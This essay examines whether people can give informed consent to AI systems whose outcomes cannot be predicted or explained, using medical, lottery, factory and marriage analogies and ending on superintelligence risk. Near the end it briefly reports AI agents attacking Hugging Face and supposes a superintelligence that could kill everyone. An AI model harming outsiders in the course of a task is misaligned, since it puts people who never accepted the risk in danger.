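Four familiar cases help to separate the three things that consent might require.

| | Can people predict the outcomes? | Can they explain them? | Did anyone ask those affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium for mood disorders | Yes, as rates | Only partly | Yes |
| The first human trial of a drug | Poorly | Often | Yes |
| A national lottery | Yes, as exact odds | In outline | Yes |
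| A well-understood factory | Yes | Yes | No |

A psychiatrist can tell a patient how often lithium prevents another episode and how often it harms the kidneys, but not exactly why it works. Few people would say this prevents the patient from consenting to take it. *Can AI Respect Patient Autonomy?* defends a similar position on AI in clinics, arguing that patients need information about the role the system plays in decisions about them, and that some uses of black-box AI are compatible with informed consent under certain conditions. One concern is whether the patient's decision remains voluntary.

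Sometimes, though, people agree only to be judged on particular grounds. A job applicant who agrees to let software judge her skills has not agreed to let it judge her postcode, and she can't find out which it uses from its 20% acceptance rate. Her consent doesn't cover the software's decision until she knows what information it is based on.

In a first human trial, researchers may understand the drug fairly well and still not know what it will do to a person. In March 2006, doctors in London gave six healthy men the first human doses of TGN1412, which stimulates certain immune cells. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had been safe in monkeys, but within a day all six men were critically ill. Researchers later found that the monkeys were probably unharmed because their version of the cells responsible for the reaction lacked the molecule that the drug acts on.

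Nobody could have given those men reliable odds, yet doctors and regulators accept that people can consent to such trials. Volunteers must be told that the risk is uncertain, and they rely on other people to limit it. An ethics committee reviews the plan, doctors watch the volunteers closely, and any volunteer can leave. After the London trial, an expert group advising the British government recommended giving the first doses of high-risk drugs to one volunteer at a time.

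Someone who buys a ticket in a lottery that draws six numbers from 59 has a 1 in 45,057,474 chance of the jackpot. She can't predict the numbers, but knowing the odds and the price is enough for her to consent. At a charity raffle, she may not know the odds because nobody has told her how many tickets there are. She can still validly consent to buying a £1 ticket because the most she can lose is £1. A firm limit on the loss can therefore make up for not knowing the probabilities. Yampolskiy's demand for data is reasonable when the possible loss is enormous, but it would be excessive for a program that recommends films.

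In the last case, engineers know exactly what comes out of a factory's chimney and why. Suppose doctors estimate that the emissions will cause two extra asthma attacks a year among 10,000 neighbours. If the owners never asked the neighbours, they don't have their consent, and neither doing more research nor publishing the figures would change that. Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, makes the same complaint about self-driving cars, since nobody asks bystanders whether they accept the risk of being hit. He raises the possibility of asking society as a whole for consent.

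If every neighbour had to agree, one person could veto a hospital or a railway. Officials usually decide such matters through permits, public hearings and courts, and people who lose are still bound by the result. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* points out that even in medicine, many decisions are justified by how they balance benefit and justice, not by respect for the patient's autonomy. The neighbours have a real complaint if nobody consulted them or their representatives, but that complaint doesn't settle whether the factory should run.

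### Radical ignorance

Some AI systems can change how they work after a person has agreed to use them. The philosopher Etye Steinberg calls the resulting problem radical ignorance in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024). People can't know when they consent what the system will become, so they can't know what they are agreeing to. The argument applies to any system that changes in this way, whatever its size or intelligence. Even if experts could predict and explain everything about this year's version, a user might learn little from them about next year's.

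But Steinberg notes that radical ignorance also exists outside AI, in settings where people seem able to give informed consent. Marriage looks like an example. Two 25-year-olds can't know who they will be living with at 60, but most of us still think they can consent to marrying.

Steinberg argues that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed if institutions protect people's autonomy. Divorce law helps do this for marriage, as ethics committees do for drug trials. Suppose a woman signs up for an AI app that helps her sleep. A year later, the company wants the app to estimate from her phone calls whether she is depressed. A law could require the company to ask for her consent again, let her keep the old service if she refuses, and delete her data if she leaves. She wouldn't have to foresee the change when she signed up because she could decide about it when it came.

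Asking people for consent again works well when a developer changes a system by releasing a new version, which the developer can test and announce. It is harder when a system learns continuously from its users, because there may be no obvious moment to ask. Inspectors could test such a system every month, but it might do harm between tests.

The user must also be able to leave. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, argues that people often realistically cannot. Someone can turn off location tracking in a social media app, but her ride-hailing app always uses it, and companies can combine data from several apps to fill the gaps. If she gives up her smartphone, she may lose touch with her community. A right to leave also does not help after an irreversible harm, so protective institutions can do much more for the user of a sleep app than for someone facing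 a system that might kill them.

### The consent gap

People also give consent when they let a developer train a model on their data. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that this consent doesn't cover what the model later produces, and they call the difference a consent gap. One of their examples is a voice actor who lets a company use her recordings to build a system that narrates audiobooks. The same model could also use her voice to endorse a politician, give financial advice or deliver hate speech, and nobody could list for her in advance everything it might say.

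Data can also reveal things a person never chose to disclose. The American retailer Target inferred from a teenager's purchases, such as vitamins and unscented products, that she was probably pregnant, and sent her advertisements for baby goods. Her father complained to the store before he learned of the pregnancy.

Consent is also hard to withdraw. European law lets people withdraw it, but by the time the actor does so, her recordings have already shaped the model's weights. One proposed remedy is to divide the training data into, say, twenty parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers. To remove her recordings, the company would have to retrain only the model that used them, which is about a twentieth of the work. The company still couldn't recall the fake recordings that people had already made and shared.

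Pistilli and Trevelin add that consenting can reduce a person's later choices, as when a lender uses her financial history to build a model that then limits her access to credit.

They write that if developers cannot "predict or explain outputs with certainty", they can't properly inform the people whose data they use. But an explanation wouldn't help the actor much. Even a complete account of how the model produces speech wouldn't tell her what customers will make it say, since that depends on what they type.

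An actor can consent to the use of her voice without foreseeing every result, just as an author can publish a novel without foreseeing every quotation from it. She can agree to one kind of use, such as reading novels aloud, as long as something limits her voice to that use. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA has made agreements with two AI voice companies that give actors some say over how their voices are used, although Pistilli and Trevelin think it is unclear how far the agreements can protect them.

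The gap is widest when nobody can enforce a limit, such as after a company publishes the model's weights and anyone can run it. The actor could still agree to that, but she would have to sign a form that explicitly permits any use. Pistilli's shorter Hugging Face essay, *Can AI Be Consentful?*, proposes replacing a single click on "I agree" with permission that people can revise as the technology changes. Like Steinberg's protections, this helps only if a revised permission takes effect.

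### What people say they want

In early 2019, two citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester had to choose between accuracy and explanation in AI systems. Each jury had 18 members of the public and met for five days. The jurors compared three systems, the most accurate of which gave no explanation, in four situations: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing which offenders to offer a rehabilitation programme.

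*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports that the jurors favoured accuracy over explanation in both health care cases. In recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanation as much as accuracy or more. Jurors who wanted explanations said these would help people learn and improve their prospects, and make bias easier to find and correct. Those who preferred accuracy cited the decisions' effects on individuals and society, and more efficient services.

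This pattern fits the lithium patient and the job applicant. A stroke patient mainly needs the right diagnosis, while a rejected applicant can use a reason to do better next time or to challenge the decision. But 36 people considering imaginary systems can't represent everyone, and a majority vote isn't consent from a patient who disagrees. The jurors also knew how accurate each system was, so their votes are evidence that people will accept systems nobody can explain if the error rate is known, but not evidence about systems whose error rate is unknown.

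More recent evidence suggests that people in the UK also want protective institutions. In a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in 2025, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier.

### Whether deployment is an experiment

The word "experiment" in step 4 matters because the rules for research on people are unusually strict. Bioethicists developed them after Nazi doctors experimented on prisoners and the US Public Health Service ran its four-decade syphilis study at Tuskegee. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that social media and, increasingly, generative AI are "constantly experimenting on human subjects."

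Some companies run experiments in the ordinary sense. If a company gives half its users a friendlier chatbot and measures which group talks to it longer, it is using people to learn something, and it could ask them first. Calling the release of a product with uncertain effects an experiment uses the word more loosely. By that standard, a new tax or road layout would also be an experiment, and governments don't get consent from every person affected by those.

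Yampolskiy can object to deploying AI systems without people's consent even if deployment isn't an experiment. A factory's owners aren't conducting research, but their neighbours can still object to the smoke. Whether a company may impose a risk on people who haven't accepted it depends on how large the risk is and whether those people can avoid it.

### Which systems the argument applies to

In an interview with The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy supports narrow AI tools, such as a model that only works out how proteins fold. He contrasts a flight-scheduling program, which testers can check for obvious mistakes, with a system that could invent new physics. His consent argument fails for most narrow tools. A patient, for example, can consent to a network reading her X-ray if she knows how often it is wrong for people like her and who checks its readings.

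A user's consent covers only some of the risks of today's AI agents. Someone who lets an agent handle her email and shopping can accept the risk to herself, especially if the company tells her what has gone wrong before and she can cap what the agent spends. But her consent doesn't cover anyone else. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to the risk when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Such outsiders need laws and oversight more than a better consent form.

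The superintelligence that Yampolskiy fears is the hardest case. It would have no track record, nobody could opt out, and it could kill everyone. He still seems wrong that people couldn't consent to it. A company could truthfully tell them that nobody knows the odds, and some might accept the risk, as volunteers do in first-in-human trials. But those volunteers risk their own bodies, while people who accepted a superintelligence would also be risking the lives of those who refused, and no number of them could consent on the others' behalf.

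A government might decide for everyone, as it does with factories. But Yampolskiy's point about missing data applies to the government too, since it couldn't weigh the risk any better than its citizens could. Supporters of superintelligence might answer that a ban also affects people who never agreed to it, such as patients whose diseases the technology might have cured. That is a real loss, although many people see a difference between failing to invent a cure for someone and exposing them to a new danger.

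Explanation matters in this case only as a means to prediction. In The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy says we would need to understand how a network reaches its decisions to have guarantees about what will happen. If engineers could guarantee in some other way that a superintelligence would never do serious harm, people could reasonably accept it without following its reasoning.

The argument therefore holds only when it rests on prediction and on whether people were asked. It is wrong to expose people to a possible catastrophe that they have not accepted and cannot escape when nobody can put a credible limit on how likely it is. This is a strong objection to building a superintelligence with what we know now, or any less capable system that could do comparable harm.
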